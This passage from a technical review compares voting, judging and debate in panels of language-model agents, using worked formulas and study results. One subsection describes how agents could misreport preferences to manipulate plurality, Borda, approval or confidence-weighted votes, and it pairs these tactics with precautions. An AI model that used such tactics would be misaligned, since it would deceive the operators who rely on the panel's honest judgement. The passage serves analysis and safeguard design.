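Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison on their legal questions. Under their consensus rule, the agents had to agree unanimously, or by a supermajority if time ran out. The agents using the voting rule ranked the solutions after a fixed number of rounds.

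| Model | Single plain answer | Consensus | Ranked vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the pressure to agree leads strong agents to find one another's errors and weak agents to accept whichever view came first. This is plausible, but the evidence covers only four models and 264 questions, and the 2-point difference for Qwen3-8B amounts to about six questions. Size is also an awkward explanation because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Neither consensus nor voting beat a single agent with the strongest model or the weakest.

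### How many approvals a proposal should need

Many panels answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to merge a piece of code, publish a claim or pass an application to the next stage. The voting rule is then the number of approvals, k out of n, that a proposal needs. Requiring only one approval lets almost every good proposal through, while requiring all n stops almost every bad one. Whether a simple majority is the right threshold depends on how much harm comes from accepting a bad proposal and how much from rejecting a good one.

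Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat the choice as a matter of minimising expected loss. Let S be the number of approvals. The loss from requiring k of them is

$$R_k = \Pr(S < k \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\,\Pr(S \ge k \mid \text{bad})$$

The first term is the share of good proposals the panel rejects, and the second is the share of bad ones it accepts, multiplied by a weight:

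$$\kappa = \frac{\text{share of proposals that are bad} \times \text{cost of accepting a bad one}}{\text{share that are good} \times \text{cost of rejecting a good one}}$$

κ is the ratio of the two costs when good and bad proposals are equally common. If nine out of ten proposals are bad and both errors cost the same, κ is 9.

The table assumes five agents who each approve good proposals 80% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time. The first four columns of numbers treat the agents as independent and use the binomial formula behind Condorcet's theorem. The last column repeats the κ = 4 case for agents whose errors are correlated.

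| Approvals needed | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Loss, κ = 1 | Loss, κ = 4 | Loss, κ = 4, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 76.3% | 0.76 | 3.05 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 10.4% | **0.16** | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.28 | **0.33** | 0.76 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 | **0.67** |

Requiring three approvals is best when both errors weigh the same, and requiring four is best when accepting a bad proposal weighs four times as much as rejecting a good one. Moving from three to four affects only proposals with exactly three approvals. Good proposals get exactly three 20.5% of the time and bad ones 8.8%, a ratio of 2.3, so the stricter rule is better once κ, the relative weight of accepting a bad proposal, exceeds 2.3. Exactly four approvals are 28 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, so requiring unanimity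 isn't better until κ reaches 28.

Correlated errors change these figures a great deal. In Li and Hai's model, an agent approves a proposal when a hidden score falls below a cutoff. Part of the score is common to all agents and part is the agent's own, and ρ is the common part's share of the variance. As the panel grows, the individual parts average out and the common part stays. If each agent is right with probability p, above one half, the error of an endlessly large majority vote is

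$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842. Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.58 on good proposals between open models of different families, and dividing 0.842 by the square root of 0.58 gives 1.105. The error is then Φ(−1.105), or about 13%. One agent alone errs 20% of the time, so even an unlimited panel removes only a third of the error. This ρ describes the hidden scores. At p = 0.8, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the agents' actual errors, which is close to the 0.39 that Kohli found and limits the panel to about three effective votes.

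The last column of the table assumes a ρ of 0.6 for both good and bad proposals. Unanimous approval now lets through 5.4% of bad proposals instead of 0.1%, and the best threshold at κ = 4 rises from four to five. But a stricter rule isn't always better, because unanimity can be a warning sign if agents make the same mistakes more often on bad proposals than on good ones. Li and Hai give an example with nine agents in which eight approvals are better evidence of quality than nine.

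Li and Hai tested the method by having 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items, each four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. The items were factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, short programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Twenty were open models with up to 35 billion parameters, and the other eight included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with their reasoning modes switched off. Li and Hai used half the items to choose thresholds and the other half to score them, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

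Their thresholds reduced the loss by 15.7% compared with a majority vote. About four fifths of that reduction came from accounting for the costs while treating the agents as independent. The rest came from modelling the correlations, which changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. For panels made of repeated samples from one model, the total reduction was only 2%, because the samples nearly always voted the same way.

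An operator with a few hundred labelled cases can choose a threshold without fitting the model. They can count how many good and bad cases received at least one approval, at least two, and so on, calculate the loss for each threshold, and check the best one on fresh cases. Choosing a value for κ is usually harder, but the value can be rough. In the example with independent agents, any κ between 0.2 and 2.3 gives a threshold of three approvals.

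### Giving some votes more weight

Confidence-weighted voting adds up the agents' confidence instead of counting heads. The score of an answer y is

$$s(y) = \sum_i c_i \,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of agent i, and the last factor is 1 if the agent chose y and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that A gives 10 as the number of guests with confidence 0.9, and B and C give 8 with confidence 0.4 each. The answer 10 then wins by 0.9 to 0.8. The rule works if agents are less sure when they are wrong. If A says 0.9 regardless, it simply hands A the decision. *MARGIN* (2026) therefore multiplies each stated confidence by a correction that depends on the agent and its level of confidence. With a correction of 0.6 for A and none for the others, A's vote would count for 0.54 and 8 would win.

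*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tried the uncorrected version with 16 samples from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks. Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 worked best, followed by three verbal levels weighted 3, 2 and 1. Both beat a plain vote. The study was small and tested only one small model, and the paper recommends validating the weights on the target task first.

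Votes can be weighted by each agent's record instead of its stated confidence. For independent voters and two equally likely options, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, log(p/(1−p)). An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The strong agent should overrule five weak ones, whose weights add up to 2.03. If the five tend to be wrong together, their combined weight should be even lower. Cooke weighting, a method from the study of human experts, also scores each member on questions with known answers. It clearly beat majority voting and equal averaging for a panel of seven models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026).

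Kohli gained almost nothing from weights of this kind, perhaps because each judge supplied only a label. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) improved on a majority vote by 8.4 points by using each model's probabilities for all the possible answers. Weights learned from the models' answers, without the correct answers, added another 5.5 points and brought accuracy to 76.9%, 2 points above the best single model. But the combined answer's average probability was 99%, far above its accuracy, so the probability is useless as a measure of confidence unless the operator recalibrates it.

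### A judge, and when a minority should win

Counting votes can't show whether an outnumbered agent has the better argument, but a judge model can read the reasoning. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, compared the two methods on the same sets of answers. They drew 81,390 pools of eight solutions to 16,278 difficult questions, mostly using DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to write the solutions and to judge them. The most common answer was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time.

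A mixture of the two did best, at just under 71%. The judge ranked the eight solutions, higher-ranked solutions received more weight, and the answer with the largest total weight won. The weight for place i among k solutions was $(k-i)^t$, with t between 2 and 4. If places start from zero and t is 2, the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Two right answers in the top two places then total 113, which beats six identical wrong answers totaling 91. A wrong answer that the judge ranks first still loses if the other seven solutions agree on a different answer.

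The judge's advantage over the vote depended on how common right answers were and how many solutions there were to choose from. Where more than five eighths of the solutions generated for a question were right, following the judge instead of the vote lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. On questions where right answers were rarest, the judge ranked them below wrong ones more often than chance would. With two solutions to choose from, the judge was 13.5 points better than the vote, and with 16 it was no better. These results probably overstate the judge's advantage somewhat, because the prompts asked the model to consider a different option each time, which produces more disagreement than ordinary sampling.

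He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had less success with a judge. Their panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions and debated them for two rounds. The agents ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these. GPT-4o then read the debates and could overrule the majority, which it did correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times. By their count, the majority was right in 74.5% of the splits and the judge in 71%. A judge helps only if it is right more often than the majority, which was harder here than in the pools of Ji and colleagues, where right answers were more often outnumbered.

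Minority Sentinel, their alternative, intervenes less. It is a small statistical classifier that estimates the probability that the minority is right from 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the dissenter kept its position and added new arguments. It overrules the majority only when that probability passes a high threshold. It did so correctly 39 times and wrongly 9 times, raising overall accuracy by 1.7 points. All 11 of its interventions on school mathematics were right, probably because it is easy to detect in the debate record when a dissenter points out an arithmetic slip.

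The true gain is likely to be smaller. He et al. chose a separate threshold for each of the six question sets, using the same questions they scored it on. With one common threshold, the gain was 1.1 points. Eight of the features also came from GPT-4o, although removing them lowered the score by only 0.3 points. An operator without such a classifier can still use the 686 splits as a base rate. The dissenter was right about a quarter of the time overall but 47% of the time on common-sense questions, so a two-to-one vote on those questions is weak evidence and a good reason to ask a person.

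### Votes that don't reflect what the agent thinks

A voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible winners, every deterministic voting rule except a dictatorship can be manipulated this way in some situation. Agents whose only goal is the right answer have little reason to misreport, but agents that represent different people or departments might.

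Agents can manipulate each rule with a different tactic. In the example of the nine agents, the two that favour B can switch their plurality votes to C and defeat A, which they like least. Under instant runoff, two of A's supporters can rank B first, so that B wins instead of C. Under Borda, agents can help their favourite by ranking a strong rival last. In the example of the five agents, A overtakes B if two of A's three supporters move B to the bottom. Under approval voting, an agent can withhold approval from a solution it finds acceptable, and under a unanimity rule, a single agent can block any decision. When votes are weighted by confidence, an agent can claim complete certainty every time.

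How well language models vote strategically is still largely unknown. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed measurements and built a test with 600 small elections. In half of them, a voter can improve its result by voting strategically. They have so far published only baselines. A random ballot improves the voter's result in 22% of the elections where that is possible, so a model has to exceed that rate to show any strategic skill.

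Some precautions against misreporting are simple. Voters may have less incentive to misreport when they don't know how the others will vote, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). This is a reason to collect every ballot before showing any of them. When agents give numerical scores, the median is safer than the average. If three agents score a proposal 6, 7 and 8, and the third raises its score to 10, the average rises from 7 to 7.7 but the median stays at 7. An agent whose only aim is to bring the median closer to its own honest score cannot gain by exaggerating.

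## Deciding whether to add debate

An operator who has collected the agents' first answers can count them straight away or let the agents debate first. Measuring what debate adds requires comparing its results with a vote on those first answers. The early papers found that debating panels gave more right answers than one agent did, which doesn't show that debate helped, because a debating panel usually ends with a vote and the vote alone could explain the gain.

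### Debate against one agent

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, complain that researchers often compared new debate methods only with an agent asked directly for its answer. They tested five published debate methods, including the one by Du and colleagues, on nine sets of questions. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and gave each method about six model calls per question.

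With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat the direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, so the early gains were real. They are less impressive when compared with other ways of improving an answer that need little computation. The table averages GPT-4o-mini's results over the seven test sets where a program can count votes. It omits the two programming tests because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

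| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 74.0% |
| One agent, told to think step by step | 79.0% |
| Debate as Du and colleagues designed it | 77.7% |
| Best of the other four debate methods | 78.2% |
| Vote over several step-by-step answers | 80.4% |

Telling a single agent to think step by step improved results more than any debate method did. Each debate method significantly outperformed step-by-step prompting in at most a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Changing the number of agents or debate rounds hardly helped.

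There were exceptions. Du and colleagues' method scored 75.4% on competition mathematics, against 74.0% for the vote. (According to the article's text, this method trailed step-by-step prompting on all nine sets, but the results table shows it ahead on both mathematics sets.) On one of the programming tests, AgentVerse scored 86%, against 78% for a single agent thinking step by step. The programming result may matter more in practice, because answers there can't simply be counted.

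Two earlier studies of GPT-3.5 had raised doubts about debate. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested debate and other methods on seven sets of questions, and none scored highest on all seven. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best debate method scored 64% and self-consistency 60%. Medprompt, which combines worked examples with a vote over answers to reshuffled questions, scored 65% at lower cost.

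Debate was also sensitive to its settings. Multi-Persona, in which one agent is assigned to contradict the other, was the worst method on the medical exam. It became the best when Smit and colleagues told its agents to agree with each other 90% of the time. They had chosen the 90% setting using a subset of the same exam questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B, and on puzzles designed to mislead intuition, disagreement helped instead. An operator who wants such gains therefore has to tune the debate on questions from the intended task.

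*Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a single agent with a three-agent debate, with and without a worked example in the prompt. Without the example, the single agent averaged 67.4% on three reasoning tasks and the debate averaged 71.7%. With it, the single agent averaged 75.6% and the debate 73.9%. Two of the three tasks had only 100 questions, so the 1.7-point gap is weak evidence that debate does harm. The single agent's 8-point gain from the example is more reliable, and it suggests improving the prompt before adding agents.

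A newer comparison, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), reports better results for debate. Cooperative debate beat single agents on most question sets and models, whether or not the single agents reasoned step by step. Other variants, including one in which the agents argue as opponents, often fell short, particularly with weak models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Since the comparison is with single agents, the gain could still come from the vote at the end rather than the discussion.

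### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li directly compared debate with independent voting. Five agents running on the same model answered each question, and the researchers counted these first answers as the independent vote. The agents then debated for two, three or five rounds in one of three layouts. In the decentralised layout, every agent reads every other agent's answer. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of the others' answers. In the centralised layout, one agent collects the others' answers and writes the updated response.

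The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on all seven question sets. The last column gives the best result from the nine debate settings, chosen separately for each set, which favours debate because nobody could have known in advance which setting would do best.

| Questions | One agent | Vote | Decentralised debate, two rounds | Best of nine debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
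| School word problems (300) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 90.3% |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Sentence completion (300) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| Common sense (300) | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Preferred reply (300) | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 75.6% |

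The vote's lead comes entirely from the first two rows. On the five multiple-choice sets, the two-round decentralised debate was 1.3 points more accurate than the vote on average. Debate's advantage there is small, at eight questions on common sense, three each on medicine and preferred replies, and two on formal logic. A second table in the same article gives 52.4% for the same debate on formal logic, which would put it behind the vote. On the preferred-reply task, which offers only two options, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

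With Llama-3.1-8B, voting had a broader advantage. Voting averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the best debate setting and 62.0% for one agent. It beat all nine debate settings on five of the seven sets, the exceptions being formal logic and preferred replies.

With stronger models, the gap between debate and voting was smaller, whichever was ahead. After one exchange, three GPT-4 agents scored within one point of their own vote on each of four question sets. Debate had one of its better results when agents were assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist. It scored 84.2% on medicine, against 82.4% for the vote, a difference of five questions.

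If the vote is this strong, why had earlier papers, including Du and colleagues', reported that debate beat it? Part of the answer may be the program that extracts the final answer from each reply. On the school word problems, Choi and colleagues scored Qwen's answers both with the extraction method from Du and colleagues' work and with their own, which tells agents to put the answer in a fixed format:

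| Extraction method | One agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 66.2% | 67.0% | 75.3% |
| Fixed format | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |

Changing the method used to extract answers reverses the result. The earlier method marked many correct answers as wrong because it failed to find them in the text. Debate gives each agent more chances to write its answer in a form the program recognises, which can look like better reasoning. Before crediting debate with a gain, an operator should read some of the answers agents gave before the debate that the program marked wrong.

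### Why the average agent stays where it was

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, like balls of different colours in an urn. An agent with 3 balls for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. (Formally, the agent draws its answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts as parameters, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Averaged over both draws, each answer's probability is its share of the balls.) In every round, the agent adds one ball for each answer it sees, including its own previous answer.

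Let $a$ be the number of balls for the right answer, $A$ the total number and $p = a/A$ the agent's belief in the right answer. The agent sees $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right. Its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{a + c}{A + n}$$

If the agents whose answers it sees are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of $c$ is $np$. Since $a = pA$,

$$E[p'] = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

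The expected belief after the debate round equals the belief before it. Mathematicians call this process a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall a lot in one evening but has an expected change of zero.

Take five agents that all start with counts of 3 and 2, and so with a belief of 0.6. Each sees all five answers, and the number of right ones varies by chance:

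| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3 and 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4 and 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6 and 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7 and 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 8 and 2 | 0.8 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. Every agent becomes more confident in the right answer after a lucky first round and less confident after an unlucky one, and these effects cancel out on average.

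### Why the vote can still get worse

Debate can make the majority vote less accurate even when each agent's average accuracy stays the same. In the example, each of the five agents is right 60% of the time both before and after debate. Before the debate, they choose independently, and their majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, they all hold the same belief, which depends on what their first answers happened to be. Averaging the majority's accuracy over the rows of the table gives 66.7%, and after a second round it falls to 66.2%.

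The vote loses accuracy because the agents have become more alike. They have all added the same five answers to their counts, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them. In this example, the correlation between two agents' errors rises from 0 to 0.05 after one round and 0.07 after two. By the Kish formula, the panel drops from 5 effective votes to 4.2 and then 3.9. The loss would be larger if, instead of counting, all five agents copied the answer of one agent picked at random. The average agent would still be right 60% of the time, but the vote would be no more accurate than that.

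In this model, debate moves the vote's accuracy towards that of the average agent, so it helps when the vote would otherwise be less accurate than the average agent. If the counts are 2 for the right answer and 3 for a tempting wrong one, the independent vote is right 31.7% of the time, and one round of debate raises that to 33.3%.

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the accuracy of an independent vote, but with counts of 3 and 2 the bound applies only to panels of more than 50 agents.

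### Where the model may not fit

The theorem assumes that each agent sees answers from agents that are, on average, as good as itself. This holds when all the agents run on the same model and see all the answers. It can fail in a sparse layout, where agents see different answers and their beliefs diverge. It also fails when one agent is stronger than the others.

Suppose one agent has counts of 8 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and four weaker agents have 5 for each. After one round, the strong agent's expected belief in the right answer falls from 0.80 to 0.72, while the others' rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The expected average stays at 0.56. Choi and colleagues prove that if all the agents are connected and have the same total count, this average is also a martingale, meaning its expected value doesn't change from round to round. If the agents that are right have larger totals,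 they move less than the others, and the average rises. Some designs are meant to produce this upward drift.

A more basic objection is that the model treats each answer as a ball in an urn and leaves out the reasoning behind it. In the party-venue problem, an agent that only counts answers sees two for 8 and one for 10, while an agent that reads A's working can check the $5 food charge against the question. The theorem describes what happens if agents only count answers, but it can't show that they do.

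In the model, a repeated answer also counts as new evidence. If B says 8 in two successive rounds, its peers add two balls for 8, even if B learned nothing in between.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction that the average accuracy of the five agents should stay constant from round to round. On most datasets, it was nearly constant. With Qwen on medicine, for example, it stayed between 80.2% and 80.3% for five rounds. But on formal logic it dropped considerably, from 49% to 40%.

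The figures also start with round 1, which here means after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent was right on 81% of the arithmetic questions, but the average agent in round 1 was right on only 54%. On the school word problems, the rates were 87% and 77%. The biggest change therefore seems to happen just before the flat part of the curve begins. It isn't clear why the first exchange did so much damage, but the agents did worse than they would have by just tallying one another's answers, which the urn model doesn't predict.

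### A proof that debate can win

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, under their assumptions, debate gives the right answer more often than a majority vote over the agents' first answers. They also report that debate was more accurate than voting in experiments where models judged answers.

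Their model starts from "concepts", by which they mean different ways of understanding a question. An agent doesn't know which concept is the true one, and it updates its belief from the question and from its peers' full replies. Write $\theta$ for a concept, $x$ for the question and $z_j$ for agent $j$'s reply. Leaving out what is specific to each agent, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

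Each reply multiplies the belief in a concept by how likely that reply would be if the concept were true. A reply with detailed, convincing reasoning can therefore count for much more than a bare answer.

The proof relies on five main assumptions:

- Agents that hold the true concept are more likely to answer correctly.
- The question itself is more likely under the true concept than under any other.
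- No agent rules out any concept completely at the start.
- The replies are independent of one another once the concept is given.
- At least one first reply is more likely under the true concept than under any other. Hu and colleagues call this the initial seed of correct reasoning.

The party-venue problem shows how a minority can win under these rules. Suppose each agent starts with even odds between the right reading, in which both venues charge for food, and the wrong one. A's working mentions the $5 charge and is 20 times as likely under the right reading as under the wrong one. B's and C's workings are each 3 times as likely under the wrong reading. Together, the three workings make the odds 20 to 9 in favour of the right reading, so the agents lean towards the answer 10, although two of the three votes were for 8.

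Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems are compatible. Debate is neutral when the agents are symmetric, as Choi and colleagues assume, and corrective when there is a correct seed, as Hu and colleagues assume.

That is roughly right, but the seed has to be a reply that the other agents can recognise as better reasoning. A correct answer somewhere on the panel isn't enough. In the urn example, at least one of the five first answers is right 99% of the time, and the average belief still doesn't rise. The theorems disagree because they differ on whether agents can tell a good argument from a bad one, and this should be measured on each task.

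Other agents' workings can outweigh even a recognisable seed. If B's and C's workings were each 5 times as likely under the wrong reading, the odds would be 20 to 25, and the agents would lean towards 8. The independence assumption makes this worse in practice, because the formula counts each repetition of a shared mistake as separate evidence. The second assumption is also doubtful for trick questions, whose wording leads many models to the same misreading.

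On simple arithmetic, the Qwen agents' vote was 99% accurate, so at least one agent had the right answer to nearly every question. After two rounds of decentralised debate, the panel's accuracy fell to 76%, even though these small models could have checked each other's working line by line.

### What is known about the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the accuracy of debate and voting on the leading reasoning models of 2026. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, which could make debate either more or less useful. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that debate helped less when the single agent reasoned better. But a stronger model may also be better at recognising a sound argument, and Hu and colleagues' theorem depends on that ability.

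The closest evidence is on how often newer models change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), panels of two or three agents debated 50 multiple-choice questions about political and social opinions. Some panels used three versions of GPT-5.6, and others combined one of these with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Agents ended the debate with the option they had chosen at the start in 92% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the panel.

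The agents' tone changed far more than their answers. They reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when instructed to be hostile. The amount of agreement or objection in a transcript is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has changed its answer.

If agents behave the same way on factual questions as on opinion questions, a vote after debate will nearly always match the vote before it, and the debate will add little except extra computation. That assumption is doubtful, because an opinion question has no error for a peer to point out, so an agent has less reason to change its answer. Qian also cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) in which debate or a related method performed better at some computing budgets and self-consistency at others. The budget matters because three agents that each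 answer once and then debate for two rounds make nine model calls, which could instead produce nine independent votes.

### When debate has room to help

An operator can use the agents' first answers to estimate how much debate might help before running any. Suppose a panel has answered 300 test questions with known answers. On 240 of them the majority is right, on 30 only a minority is right, and on the other 30 no agent is right. A vote scores 80%. Debate could raise that score mainly on the 30 questions where a minority is right, but it could also lead agents to abandon correct answers on the 240 that the majority already gets right.

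If debate rescues 12 of the 30 questions where only a minority was right at the start (40%) but spoils 12 of the 240 where the majority was right (5%), the group's accuracy doesn't improve. Because right majorities are eight times as common as right minorities here, the rescue rate must be more than eight times the spoiling rate for debate to help, unless debate also finds answers that no agent had at the start.

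Debate is therefore most worth trying when some agents often have the right answer but are outvoted, and when the others can check that answer once they see it. There is less reason to add debate when the vote is already nearly always right, as in Choi and colleagues' arithmetic tests, or when all the agents lack the same knowledge. It is harder to tell whether debate helps on tasks whose answers can't be counted as votes, such as summarization. When Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of 30 news articles, the scores for overlap with reference summaries hardly changed from round to round.

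## Designing a debate that can beat a vote

A vote counts only the agents' answers. Debate has the best chance of beating it when agents know something their answers don't reveal, such as a fact that only one of them holds, or how sure they are. An operator can also improve the result by skipping debate on questions where it is more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

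### Facts that only some agents hold

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the same information. Since 1985, social psychologists have studied groups whose members have different information, using a task called a hidden profile, in which the shared facts point to the wrong option and members' private facts point to the right one.

Suppose three agents must choose the stronger of two job candidates, meaning the one with more positive findings. The numbers below are adapted from a five-agent test in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

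| Positive findings | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| In the briefing that everyone reads | 3 | 1 |
| In each agent's private notes | 1 | 2 |
| Visible to each agent at the start | 4 | 3 |
| In all the notes together | 6 | 7 |

Every agent sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger one, so an independent vote is unanimous and wrong. Repeating the vote with the same agents wouldn't change that. A discussion can, depending on which notes the agents disclose. If each agent discloses its two notes for the stronger candidate, they all see seven findings for that candidate and four for the other, and they change their minds. If each discloses only the note that supports its current choice, they all see six findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger one, so the wrong choice looks better supported than before.

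Groups of people often fail such tasks. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), they spend much more of the discussion on facts everyone already knows than on facts only one member knows.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. In one of them, four village leaders have to choose an evacuation route. They all know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire has blocked the truck. Only someone with all four facts can see that the bridge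 and the tunnel are both unsafe, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share. The low scores before discussion therefore come from how the tasks were selected, and the real result is the scores after discussion. The table gives the share of agents, or people, who chose the right option.

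| | Before discussion | After discussion | Alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, all tasks | 8–22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Groups of four people, the same three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

To find out why the groups failed, the researchers changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks:

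| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could work out the answer once they had the facts. In free discussion, they usually didn't share those facts. Nobody had told them that the others knew different things, and weaker groups often agreed on a town before the decisive facts came up. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. The agents may also have shared less because the basic instructions called for messages of one or two sentences.

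"Exchange, then decide" is the most useful of these procedures for an operator who doesn't know which facts matter. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. The gain may be smaller on other tasks, because free discussion did unusually badly on these 18. Across all of HiddenBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% with free discussion.

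Newer models still lose accuracy when the facts are divided among them. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on decisions drawn from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. They identified the smallest set of facts that settles each decision, then either gave the whole set to one model or gave each agent one fact. Dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents. Operators should therefore give one agent all the facts when they can, and use a panel to pool facts only when the material is too long or too confidential for one agent to read.

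### How withheld dissent changes the result

Mansuri and colleagues also worked out when a few agents with the right answer can win over the rest. In their model there are two possible answers. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway with probability $c$, the withholding rate. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability $a$. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider after seeing others dissent, and $\gamma$ measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. While agents with the right answer are rare, each round multiplies their share by

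$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

Their share grows if this factor is above 1, which means that the withholding rate has to be below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the threshold is 0.55. The correct minority grows by 27% a round if agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold it 70% of the time.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by asking each agent for a private answer as well as a public one. On three of four sets of tasks, the gain from discussion shrank as a panel's withholding rate rose further above its threshold. The fourth showed no clear pattern. The gain increased when the researchers told agents to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else's, and decreased when they told agents to value cohesion.

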